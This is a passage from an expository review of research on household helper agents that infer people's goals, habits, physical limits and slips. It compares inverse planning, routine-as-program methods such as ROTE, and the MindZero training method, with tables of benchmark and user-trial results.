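| Child, containers up high | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Child, destination up high | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Wheelchair, objects on the floor | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Wheelchair, obstacles | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
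| Bicycle, shopping | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Frail, moving furniture | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

The rule-following helper picks from the available objects at random instead of inferring what its partner wants, yet it performed nearly as well as the GPT-4 helper in most tasks. The difference was clearly larger than the standard errors only in the shopping task, where the GPT-4 helper saw its partner pick up an apple and correctly inferred that it should collect other fruit. The GPT-4 helper was worse at watching the child, who was away from the partner 38% of the time, compared with 30% with the rule-following helper.

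In the obstacle task, the GPT-4 helper often carried objects by itself when it could have cleared a path for the wheelchair. These results are from mid-2024, so they are weak evidence of what current language models could do.

The helper that knew the goal also had perfect object recognition and a record of the task's progress. Otherwise it followed much the same rules as the simpler helper, with no special reasoning about its partner's limits. Du and colleagues treat its score as close to the best possible. If so, a helper can do well on this benchmark mainly by fetching the right objects, without understanding what its partner can or can't do.

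Du and colleagues also tried the Smart Help method in CHAIC. In five of the eight tasks, the helper and its partner together delivered less than the partner did alone. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of learning from images and to slow collection of training data, so the result is weak evidence against inferring a partner's capability in general.

### Who decided what the limits were like

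Cao and colleagues don't report consulting disabled or older people or running trials with human participants. Du and colleagues cite research on designing robots with such users, but their main paper doesn't describe consulting them or testing CHAIC with users. They acknowledge that physical limits are hard to simulate realistically, that their rules make the partners behave too uniformly, and that the four partners don't represent every kind of limitation.

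People with long-standing physical limits often plan around them. A wheelchair user may keep everyday plates on a low shelf, use a grabbing tool or ask a visitor to get something down. The simulated partners reveal their limits mainly by trying and failing, so their capabilities are easier to infer than those of someone who never reaches for the high shelf.

The penalty in Smart Help has a similar problem because it rests on the assumption that people want help only with what they can't do. Someone with arthritis may be able to open a jar and still prefer not to, and another person may want to keep trying after several failures. Cao and colleagues chose the 30-point penalty themselves, and only people who receive such help could say whether it reflects how they feel.

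## Routines as an alternative to planning, 2025

Inverse planning assumes that people choose their actions to reach a goal, even when they hold a false belief or can't reach the top shelf. But a lot of what people do at home is habit. Someone making coffee may take a mug from the same cupboard every morning without thinking about where the nearest one is. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, predict such behaviour with small computer programs that describe a person's routine, without inferring what the person wants.

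### Whether people expect habits from each other

People who watch others mostly expect them to plan. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) showed 264 people a map on which someone always took the same route home from work. When a shortcut opened, 94% of those who had seen the usual route twice predicted that the commuter would take the shortcut, as did 86% of those who had seen the route eight times. Both groups probably expected too much planning. In earlier maze research cited in the paper, most people who had repeated a route nine times overlooked half of the shortcuts that opened later.

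Everyday objects made people think of habit more readily. In another story, a new employee learns that the office door sticks if the knob is turned anticlockwise. Participants predicted which way the employee would turn it, from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average was 83 if the knobs at the employee's home turned clockwise and 41 if anticlockwise. In a follow-up with anticlockwise knobs at home, the average was 33 for an employee in a hurry and 64 for one who hesitated first.

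A model that matches onlookers could therefore share their bias towards planning. Asking the person may not help either. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) describes research in which people with stronger habits were more certain of their intentions, although those intentions predicted their behaviour less well. If residents label recordings of their own chores with goals, some of the labels may be explanations they made up afterwards.

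### Writing a program for a person

Jha and colleagues' method, ROTE (representing others' trajectories as executables), works like this:

1. A language model reads what the person has done so far and writes 30 short Python programs that might explain it. Its instructions are to treat the person as having a few internal states, such as "fetching a mug", with fixed rules for moving between them.
2. Each program starts with a prior probability, based on how likely the language model was to write that exact text. Longer programs tend to get lower priors.
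3. ROTE compares each program's predictions with the person's actual moves and updates the probabilities.
4. It replaces programs that predicted none of the moves correctly.
5. It runs the programs from the current situation. Each votes for an action, with a weight equal to its probability, and the action with the largest total is the prediction.

The update is Bayes' rule with programs in place of goals:

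P(program | actions so far) ∝ P(program) × P(a₁ | s₁, program) × P(a₂ | s₂, program) × …

ROTE assigns a probability of 1 − ε to the action that a program predicts and divides ε equally among the other actions, which allows for occasional slips. If there are six possible actions and ε = 0.1, a single move that fits only one of two programs multiplies the odds in favor of that program by 45 (0.9 against 0.02).

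### A mug beside the kettle

A routine program might have the person take a mug from its usual cupboard, fill the kettle at the tap, switch it on and add the coffee. A planner with the goal of making coffee would do the same on most mornings, but not all.

| What is different today | Planner that wants coffee | Routine program |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Opens the cupboard | Opens the cupboard |
| A clean mug is beside the kettle | Takes that mug | Opens the cupboard |
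| The helper has already filled the kettle | Switches it on after getting a mug | Carries it to the tap after getting a mug |
| The coffee has run out | Looks for more | Reaches for the empty jar, then has no rule to follow |

The second row could mislead a helper. Suppose the helper initially thinks there is a 90% chance that the person wants coffee and a 10% chance that they want cereal, which requires a bowl from the cupboard. The person takes three steps left, away from the clean mug. With the same step probabilities as before (0.88 and 0.12), inverse planning lowers the probability of coffee to 2%.

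Suppose the helper considers three programs: coffee with a mug from the cupboard (45%), coffee with the nearest mug (45%) and cereal (10%). The three steps practically rule out the nearest-mug program but fit the other two, so the probability of coffee is still 82%.

### Tests in grids and simulated homes

Jha and colleagues first tested ROTE in a 10-by-10 grid with walls and coloured blocks. They wrote ten scripts for a character to follow, such as patrolling the walls clockwise or carrying a green block to a corner, and recorded 1,000 runs of 50 steps. Only three of the scripts used a search algorithm to plan a route.

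Ten people then acted out each script for 30 moves without seeing the code. Because they were following routines on request, the results can't show how often people follow routines in their own kitchens, and the task suited a method that looks for routines.

The household test used Partnr, a simulator in which an assistant does chores in furnished homes. Language models, not people, controlled the characters. The one prediction per episode was which of 19 tools, such as picking up or exploring, the character would use just before the episode ended. It didn't have to include the object.

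The table shows each method's best result across the language models tested. AutoToM is an inverse-planning method in which a language model proposes the person's possible goals and beliefs. The chance column shows the result expected from guessing randomly among the available actions.

| Who was acting | Chance | ROTE | Language model asked directly | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts in the grid, next ten moves | 17% | 52% | 34% | 20% |
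| People in the grid, next ten moves | 17% | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| Language models in Partnr, next tool | 5% | 54% | 33% | 5% |

A model trained by imitation also did significantly worse than ROTE in all three tests. ROTE was still wrong about two-thirds of people's moves.

AutoToM's scores are weak evidence against inverse planning in general. They were close to chance, and with two of the three language models AutoToM scored exactly zero, which suggests that it often failed to produce a usable answer. The language models were small, with at most 16 billion parameters. The comparison also didn't include a conventional planner, which could calculate the value of every move for each possible goal in a grid this size.

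The researchers also asked 25 people to predict the next five moves of the human players, and report that ROTE was as accurate as these people. For the scripted characters, ROTE and people did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.31 for one move and 0.17 for several), but this doesn't establish that they were equally accurate, just as it didn't establish a match for the human-likeness ratings in Watch-And-Help. People also had the advantage of seeing three example runs first. ROTE was better at predicting simple repetition, such as moving up until blocked and then down, while people were much better when the player had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

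ROTE was slower than the imitation model or a direct query to a language model at predicting a single move, because it first had to write and check its programs. It could then rerun them with almost no computation, whereas the methods that query a language model had to do so at every step. The computation ROTE needed therefore grew far more slowly as the predictions got longer. A conventional planner would share some of this advantage, since it can reuse the values it has calculated for a goal.

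*Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms* (2026) used programs to describe routines that people had invented themselves. Pairs developed strategies for choosing spaces in a car park, and a language model wrote programs to represent them. The best-fitting programs had an average consistency score of only 0.40 in the first block of the task and 0.68 in the second.

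### Whether inverse planning can account for habits

One reply is to lower the rationality parameter β, so that the model assigns mistakes a higher probability. With β = 0.25 in the mug example, the probability of coffee falls to 67% instead of 2%. But the same walk to the cupboard would be just as improbable under the model tomorrow.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) used the softmax rule to predict people's moves in Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked recordings. The rule did no better than random guessing in any of three kitchens, even though the goal was known. Players kept making the same inefficient move whenever they returned to the same situation, and the model never learned to expect it. Lowering β would not fix this, because it only brings the model closer to random guessing.

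A better reply is to treat habits as part of the prior. Laidlaw and Dragan did this with probabilities over whole policies, where a policy π is a complete rule for what to do in every situation:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is how well someone can expect to do by following policy π. Policies with a higher J(π) start out more probable, but each observed move changes the probabilities. Suppose "always use the nearest mug" starts at 0.88 and "always use the cupboard" at 0.12. If the person walks past the clean mug to the cupboard once, this model will predict the cupboard again tomorrow, while the softmax model will still give the cupboard a probability of 0.12.

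After watching less than three minutes of play, this model predicted real players nearly as well as one trained on many recordings of people. Helpers trained with it also scored higher than helpers trained with the softmax model, although an imitation program played the human in that test. These results are good evidence that a goal-based model can include habits, but they don't show that it can infer a hidden goal, because the researchers supplied the goal and left inferring it for later work.

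Other work supports parts of this reply. *Habits and goals in synergy* (2023) describes a simulated agent that plans towards goals using only its habitual movements, much as a person moving a mug normally uses a familiar grip. Planning this way requires less computation, but the agent may be unable to reach goals that lie outside its habits. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, found that inverse planning matched onlookers' inferences better when it assumed that people prefer predictable plans.

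Defenders of inverse planning can also argue that goals generalise better than routines. If the mugs move to a new cupboard, someone who wants coffee will look for them there. The evidence on new rooms is mixed. Jha and colleagues gave ROTE 20 steps of a scripted character's behaviour, then used the programs it inferred to predict the character's next ten moves in a different grid. ROTE was less accurate than in the original grid but still beat the other methods, including AutoToM. But the characters followed the same script in both grids, so the test doesn't show what happens when a person's goal changes.

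Research on long-term household routines gives some support for keeping goals. *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling* (2022) introduced HOMER, a dataset of several weeks of simulated life in five VirtualHome households. *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance* (2023) added more variation within each household and trained its models on 60 days of observation. A helper that learns such patterns can prepare coffee at 8am before the person does anything. Patel and Chernova point out in *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) that a helper that infers goals only from current actions has to wait for the person to act.

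Earlier tests used simulated people who carried on with their routine whatever the helper did. When Patel and Chernova had a language model adapt the person's behaviour to the helper, earlier methods did very badly, and some created more work than they saved. Their method, which learns to anticipate goals from past behaviour, did much better. This suggests that a helper can benefit from using both routines and goals, although the person was still simulated.

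### Slips and omissions

People also make mistakes that follow from neither good planning nor habit. *HelpMeOut* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a program can detect such mistakes during 50 kinds of household task. The program is given the task, such as making toast and coffee, and has to determine after each action whether something has gone wrong.

The dataset has 12,000 episodes with errors and 8,000 without. The researchers generated the errors using rates from studies of 130 people with strokes, brain injuries or dementia. The simulated person becomes more likely to forget parts of a task as it goes on. Each part has an activation level of 0.48 × 0.8ᵏ plus random noise, where k is its position, and the person skips any part whose level falls below 0.3. If k starts at 0, the chance of skipping is about 4% for the first part, 20% for the second and 47% for the third, before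 the researchers select episodes to match the clinical rates.

The last column of the table is for a planner that knows the true goal, sometimes makes a random available move and then replans, and stops only when it reaches the goal.

| Error | Example | Would random noise produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Butters bread before toasting it | Sometimes |
| Anticipation | Puts fruit in the fridge before slicing it | Sometimes, but the planner would take it out again |
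| Perseveration | Adds sugar again after buttering the toast | Rarely, because it takes several wrong moves in a row |
| Spatial misreach | Opens an unrelated cupboard and leaves with nothing | Rarely, for the same reason |
| Action addition | Puts an unrelated object on the breakfast tray | Rarely, for the same reason |
| Omission | Never stirs the coffee | No, because the goal is still unmet |
| Object substitution | Uses jam instead of butter and leaves it at that | No, because the goal is still unmet |
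| Capture | Slices the wrong item and leaves the right one whole | No, because the goal is still unmet |
| Tool substitution | Stirs with a fork | No, because the simulator normally requires a spoon |

Omissions are the most common errors in the dataset, at 42%, and this planner would never make one. The simulated resident in Watch-And-Help has the same limitation. It may search the wrong room, but it won't forget a step such as setting out the forks.

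Inverse planning can account for some of these mistakes if its model of the person includes them. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extended Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' limited planner so that the actor could also confuse goals or carry out the wrong action. In one example, an actor trying to spell "pear" stacked blocks to spell "paer". People and the extended model both inferred that the intended word was "pear", but the softmax model assigned a higher probability to "reap" because it was fewer moves away. The extended model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.86 on the word task and 0.87 on a maze task. The softmax model did well when a mistake took only one or two moves to undo, so random noise is a reasonable approximation for short detours.

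Comparing a person's actions with an efficient plan is a poor way to detect mistakes. One program in HelpMeOut was given the general goal and used the same planner that had generated the correct episodes. It raised an alarm when an action left more work to do than the plan allowed. This caused false alarms in 62% of the correct episodes, because people can do a task properly without taking the shortest route.

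The best trained program raised false alarms in 12% of correct episodes, but its first alarm came at the right step in only 38% of the episodes that had an error before the end. On a smaller set, people reached 73%, with false alarms in 17%. The larger language models, when allowed to reason, reached 42% to 50%, with false alarms in 30% to 77%. Newer models may do better.

These figures come from generated mistakes. Two experts reviewed 12 of the errors and found 10 plausible, but the researchers didn't test the programs on recordings of patients. The correct episodes also leave out harmless habits such as alternating between the toast and the coffee, so a real kitchen would probably cause more false alarms.

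HelpMeOut counts a step as forgotten only when the person declares the task finished, since they could still do it later. The person's routine might reveal the omission earlier. If someone always stirs their coffee straight after pouring the water, a routine program could detect the missing stir at the next action. ROTE would need changes to do this reliably, because ε allows for isolated slips, whereas a program that kept predicting the stir could be wrong about every action that followed. ROTE would then discard a correct description of the routine because of one lapse.

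## Training language models to infer household goals, 2026

A helper that infers goals has to keep up with the person it is helping. Exact inverse planning needs a plan for every possible goal, and Online Watch-And-Help has 661 of them. The planner in Watch-And-Help took about 0.05 seconds to choose one move, so doing this for every goal would take about 33 seconds, and the helper would have to repeat it after each of the resident's actions. NOPA considered only 20 goals at a time, but it still had to run the resident's planner for each. In 2025, researchers replaced such planners with language models, which made the method more flexible but not much faster. In 2026, *MindZero* moved most of the computation into training, which takes place before the helper assists anyone.

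### Language models as part of the inference

The scalable Bayesian planner of Zhang and colleagues answers questions about videos of people searching VirtualHome apartments. It uses a language model to estimate how likely each action would be for each possible goal and belief. Large models contain more knowledge about the world, but small ones take less computation to train on the simulator. The method combines them by multiplying the large model's probability for an action by the ratio of the small model's probability after training to its probability before training. If the large model gives opening the fridge a probability of 0.3, and training has raised the small model's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the method doubles 0.3 to 0.6, then rescales the values for all actions so that they sum to 1.

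With models of up to 405 billion parameters, the planner answered 81.3% of questions correctly on MMToM-QA, a test with two choices per question, while people scored 93.0%. Each video shows about 36 actions, so comparing two explanations of a whole video takes about 72 probability estimates. A helper in a home would need many more estimates because it would have far more than two goals to compare.

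*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also automated the decision about what to infer. A language model starts with the fewest mental states that could answer the question and uses only the latest action. It lists a few possibilities for each mental state and estimates the probabilities used in Bayes' rule. If the answer is too uncertain, the method adds another mental state or an earlier action and tries again.

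In one story, a florist sees some fresh roses, a monkey damages them unnoticed, and the florist starts arranging them in a bouquet. AutoToM began with the state of the roses and what the florist might have seen, which left a 50% probability that the florist believed the roses were fresh. It then added the florist's goal and action. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to use roses they knew were damaged, so the action is evidence that the florist hadn't noticed the damage.

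AutoToM raised the accuracy of the language model GPT-4o on MMToM-QA from 44.0% to 75.5%, but it has to query the model several times per question. In the final version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues report that the method can also make inferences during a task to guide an agent's decisions. MindZero nevertheless left AutoToM out of its tests of helpers because it was too slow.

### A reward for explaining actions

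*MindZero* trains a small language model to propose goals directly. At each step of a household chore, the model reads a description of the apartment and the resident's actions so far, then lists ten possible goals with a probability for each. The training never reveals the true goal. Instead, it rewards the model for proposing goals that make the observed actions likely:

R = Σ qᵢ × [ln P(actions | goal i) + ln P(goal i)] − Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ

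Here qᵢ is the probability the model gives to goal i. The first sum is the expected log likelihood of the actions plus the log prior of the goal. The second sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy, which is larger when the model spreads its probability more evenly.

Suppose the resident takes a plate from a cupboard. This action has a probability of 0.3 if the goal is to set the table and 0.1 if the goal is to load the dishwasher. Each goal has a prior probability of 0.5. The table shows the reward for four possible answers.

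| Probability given to setting the table | Log likelihood plus log prior | Entropy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.90 | 0 | −1.90 |
| 0.75 | −2.17 | 0.56 | −1.61 |
| 0.50 | −2.45 | 0.69 | −1.75 |
| 0 | −3.00 | 0 | −3.00 |

The best answer is 0.75, which is also what Bayes' rule gives. A model that learned to maximise this reward would therefore give the same answers as inverse planning without doing the calculation each time.

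The likelihood discourages goals that don't fit what the resident has done. The entropy keeps the model from becoming certain too early. Without it, the best answer in the table would assign a probability of 1 to the goal of setting the table after a single plate. The prior keeps the model from proposing a goal that includes every object in the apartment, which would seem to fit whatever the resident picks up. It also penalises implausible goals, such as putting an apple in the dishwasher.

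The formula still has a loophole because it doesn't penalise duplicate goals. If the model lists "set the table" twice with a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy counts these as two different goals and the reward rises to −1.20, higher than for any answer in the table. The model's instructions call for diverse goals, which may discourage duplicates.

The model writes 32 answers for each situation, and the training algorithm makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The model goes through the 968 situations in the household training data 20 times, which produces about 620,000 answers with ten goals each. The method therefore still evaluates a very large number of goals, but it does so before the helper starts work.

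### Who judges the actions

MindZero estimates how likely someone with a given goal would be to act as observed, using a different method in each of its two settings. A planner calculates this likelihood in a simple grid world, where a simulated person brings two coloured blocks together. In the home, a language model with 235 billion parameters estimates both the likelihood and the prior, using prompts similar to AutoToM's. The household version is inverse planning only in a loose sense, since no program works out how to do the chore for each goal.

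MindZero's household judge has no access to the resident's planner, which removes part of NOPA's shared-planner problem. But the same kind of planner controlled the resident in both the training and test episodes, so the small model could still learn planner habits that real people don't have.

Using a language model as the judge probably also makes the prior more important. A planner whose goal included every object would have dozens of reasonable first moves, so each would have a low probability. But a language model may rate picking up a fork as a good fit for any goal that includes forks. In the grid world, every goal has exactly two blocks, so the model can't add more, and the researchers gave all goals the same prior.

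### Accuracy on questions

The researchers first tested the method on MMToM-QA. Qwen3-4B, an openly available model with 4 billion parameters, answered 42.8% of the questions correctly on its own, 54.7% with AutoToM and 72.7% after MindZero training. AutoToM used more than 13 times as much computation per question as the trained model.

The comparison favours MindZero because its model was trained on 4,866 two-choice questions built from the benchmark's training episodes, while AutoToM had no such training. AutoToM still got the highest score, 80.2%, when it used Gemini-3-Flash, a much more capable language model from Google. Explicit inference is slow, but with a strong language model it was the most accurate method for questions that don't need an instant answer.

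### Speedup with a simulated resident

For the household test, the researchers ran 16 episodes of Online Watch-And-Help three times each. The helpers all used NOPA's method for deciding how to help, so they differed only in the model they used to infer the goal.

| Model that inferred the goal | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B with MindZero training | 19.1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with MindZero training | 17.4% |
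| Qwen3-235B, the judge used in training | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B with MindZero training | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 1.7% |
| Random goal | −2.2% |

A speedup of 19.1% would shorten a 60-step chore to about 50 steps. The untrained model would save only about one step.

The trained 4-billion-parameter model was more useful than the much larger model that had judged its answers. This is plausible because judging whether an action fits a proposed goal may be easier than thinking of the right goal, and because the small model, unlike the large one, had practiced with this simulator. The large models answered without extended reasoning so they could keep up with the resident, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the table is weak evidence of what the best general models can do now.

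The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, gained only two percentage points over its untrained version. It couldn't produce answers in the required format, so the researchers first trained it to copy the output of an untrained Llama-3.1-8B. They think it also learned that model's poor guesses. Yet on MMToM-QA, where it was trained separately, Llama-3.2-3B scored 77.8%, the highest of the three trained models. Models taking MMToM-QA choose between two given answers, which is evidently a poor test of whether they can propose goals and keep their estimates steady throughout a chore.

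In the grid world, Gemini-3-Flash correctly answered 68.0% of two-choice questions about the simulated person's goal but gave no speedup as a helper. Its guesses kept changing, so the helper kept changing direction and never picked up a block before the task ended. Models trained with MindZero gave speedups of 23.0% and 24.5%.

The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time, using Qwen3-4B in the home.

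| Version | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Full method | 19.1% |
| Without the prior | 17.0% |
| One goal instead of several | 10.3% |
| Without the entropy term | 5.2% |

Removing the prior lowered the speedup by only 2.1 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 16 episodes. The entropy term seems more important. Without it, the helper could still list ten goals but did worse than a version that proposed only one, apparently because extra goals help little when the model assigns nearly all the probability to the wrong one.

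### Why these scores can't be compared with NOPA's

In the NOPA study, a helper that knew the true goal had a speedup of 1.29, or 129%. It would be easy to conclude that MindZero's 19.1% is a poor result, but the two studies had different tests:

- NOPA's test had 100 episodes covering five chores. MindZero's had 16 covering four.
- NOPA's network learned from up to 6,000 episodes. MindZero's model learned from 20, though it was already a language model with some general knowledge of homes.
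- Nobody told NOPA's helper what kinds of chore to expect. MindZero's instructions list five kinds of chore, 11 kinds of object and five destinations, and add that the resident will stick to one chore and one destination.

MindZero tested neither NOPA nor a helper that knew the true goal, so the maximum possible speedup on its 16 episodes is unknown. If the maximum were 25%, MindZero would be close to it, but if it were 129%, MindZero could improve a lot. Running NOPA and a helper with the true goal on the same episodes would settle this.

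One of the test apartments may also have been used in training. The paper says that the training and test apartments differ, but its appendix lists one of the seven apartments in both sets.

As of December 2026, these appear to be the latest published scores on Online Watch-And-Help. The scores in *From Assumptions to Actions* do not measure goal inference, because its agents know their common goal from the start.

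### Twelve people and four chores

The researchers also had 12 university students play the resident in four of the test chores. The students worked alone or with a helper that used one of three models. The screen showed them the task and their progress, so they always knew the goal and had no reason to change it.

| Chore | Steps alone | With untrained Qwen3-4B | With MindZero | With Gemini-3-Flash |
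|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 3 | 70 | 56 | 51 | 50 |
| Task 5 | 47 | 58 | 44 | 39 |
| Task 8 | 47 | 43 | 41 | 44 |
| Task 13 | 114 | 119 | 97 | 91 |
| Average speedup | – | 2.6% | 19.7% | 23.4% |

The evidence that training helped is fairly good for such a small study. The trained model did better than the untrained one on all four chores, and the untrained model slowed people down on two. A 90% confidence interval for the benefit of training, based on the four pairs of speedups, runs from about 7 to 28 percentage points.

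The comparison with Gemini-3-Flash is much less certain. The researchers report no significant difference (p = 0.24) and describe the two as comparable. A paired test on the four average speedups gives that p-value if one-sided and 0.49 if two-sided. The 90% interval for the difference runs from 7 points in MindZero's favour to 15 in Gemini's, so the result doesn't establish that they are equally good. It does show that a model small enough to run locally can give people useful help, which would matter to anyone who doesn't want to send an outside company a record of their movements around the kitchen.

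Average results with the simulated resident were surprisingly close to those with people, at 19.1% against 19.7% for the trained model and 2.3% against 2.6% for the untrained one. Some of this closeness must be luck, because the standard errors in the human trial were 6.3 and 9.0 points and people did only 4 of the 16 test chores. MindZero did slightly better than Gemini-3-Flash in simulation, but people did slightly better with Gemini. As in the earlier household trials, the simulated resident predicted large differences between helpers well, but not small ones.

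### What the model learns from its simulated partners

MindZero uses inverse planning to train the helper but not to simulate its partner. In both settings, the partner plans for a given goal and does not infer the helper's goal. Each partner also has regular habits that a model can learn, and in the grid world the researchers describe the most useful habit explicitly.

The simulated person in the grid world always picks up the nearer of the two blocks first and carries it to the farther one. The instructions for MindZero's model include this rule, but those for the untrained models don't. If there are eight blocks and the person heads for the third-nearest, the rule narrows the candidates for the second block from seven to the five that are farther away. Some of MindZero's advantage therefore probably comes from this hint rather than from the training.

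The helper's planner also predicts that the person will go for the nearer block, and the helper usually heads for the other one. This division of labour works well with the simulated person. If a real person preferred to start with the farther block, the helper might go for it too, but nobody tested the grid-world helper with people.

During testing, the simulated person takes a random action 15% of the time, so there is an 80% chance of at least one over ten steps. Otherwise, it almost always takes the best action. The random actions test whether the model can ignore an occasional odd move, but they don't produce omissions like those in HelpMeOut, where Wang and colleagues deleted whole parts of a task.

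Omissions could be a particular problem for MindZero's reward, which scores goals by the actions the resident took. Suppose a resident means to set out plates and forks but forgets the forks. The goal "plates only" explains everything the resident did, so the model could get a high reward for inferring it, and a helper using that model might not bring the forks. A person would know that people usually want forks with their plates. The prior could provide some of this knowledge, but a table with only plates isn't absurd enough for the prior to rule out.

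The simulated person in the grid world also moves only every second step while carrying a block, to represent the block's weight. This gives the helper more time to fetch the other block, so the speedup depends partly on how slow the designers made the person.

The researchers acknowledge that MindZero doesn't model recursive reasoning between agents, so it doesn't consider what the resident thinks the helper is doing. This matters once people start to rely on the helper. Suppose the helper has brought two plates and the resident, expecting it to bring the other two, goes to get the forks. Because the resident is no longer fetching plates, the model could become less confident that more are needed. A helper that understood why the resident had stopped would become more confident.

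### Training without the true goals

Collecting labels of people's true goals at home is slow and intrusive, because somebody has to ask them or annotate recordings of them. MindZero's main attraction is that it doesn't need these labels. But a model can learn to predict behaviour without representing what the person wants, and this is hard to detect without labels.

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* that researchers should start with simulations in which they know the agents' true mental states. They trained a model on simulated pedestrians choosing among 24 places, and gave it each pedestrian's true preferences, destination and beliefs about which places were open. They could then edit the model's inferred beliefs, which would not exist separately in a model that had only memorised routes. Marking a place as closed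 generally made the model less likely to predict a visit there, though the effect was complex.

MindZero partly addresses this concern, because its model outputs its proposed goals explicitly and the researchers compared them with the simulated resident's true goals. The proposals became steadily more accurate during the chore. But for the human trial, the researchers report only steps and speedup, although they had assigned the goals and could have checked the model's guesses against them.

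MindZero also did not train the same small model on the simulator's true goals. The simulator records these goals, so the comparison would have been easy, and it would have shown how much accuracy the method loses by training without labels. If the loss is small, the next step would be to train on recordings of people doing chores in their own kitchens. So far, all of MindZero's household training has used a simulated resident.
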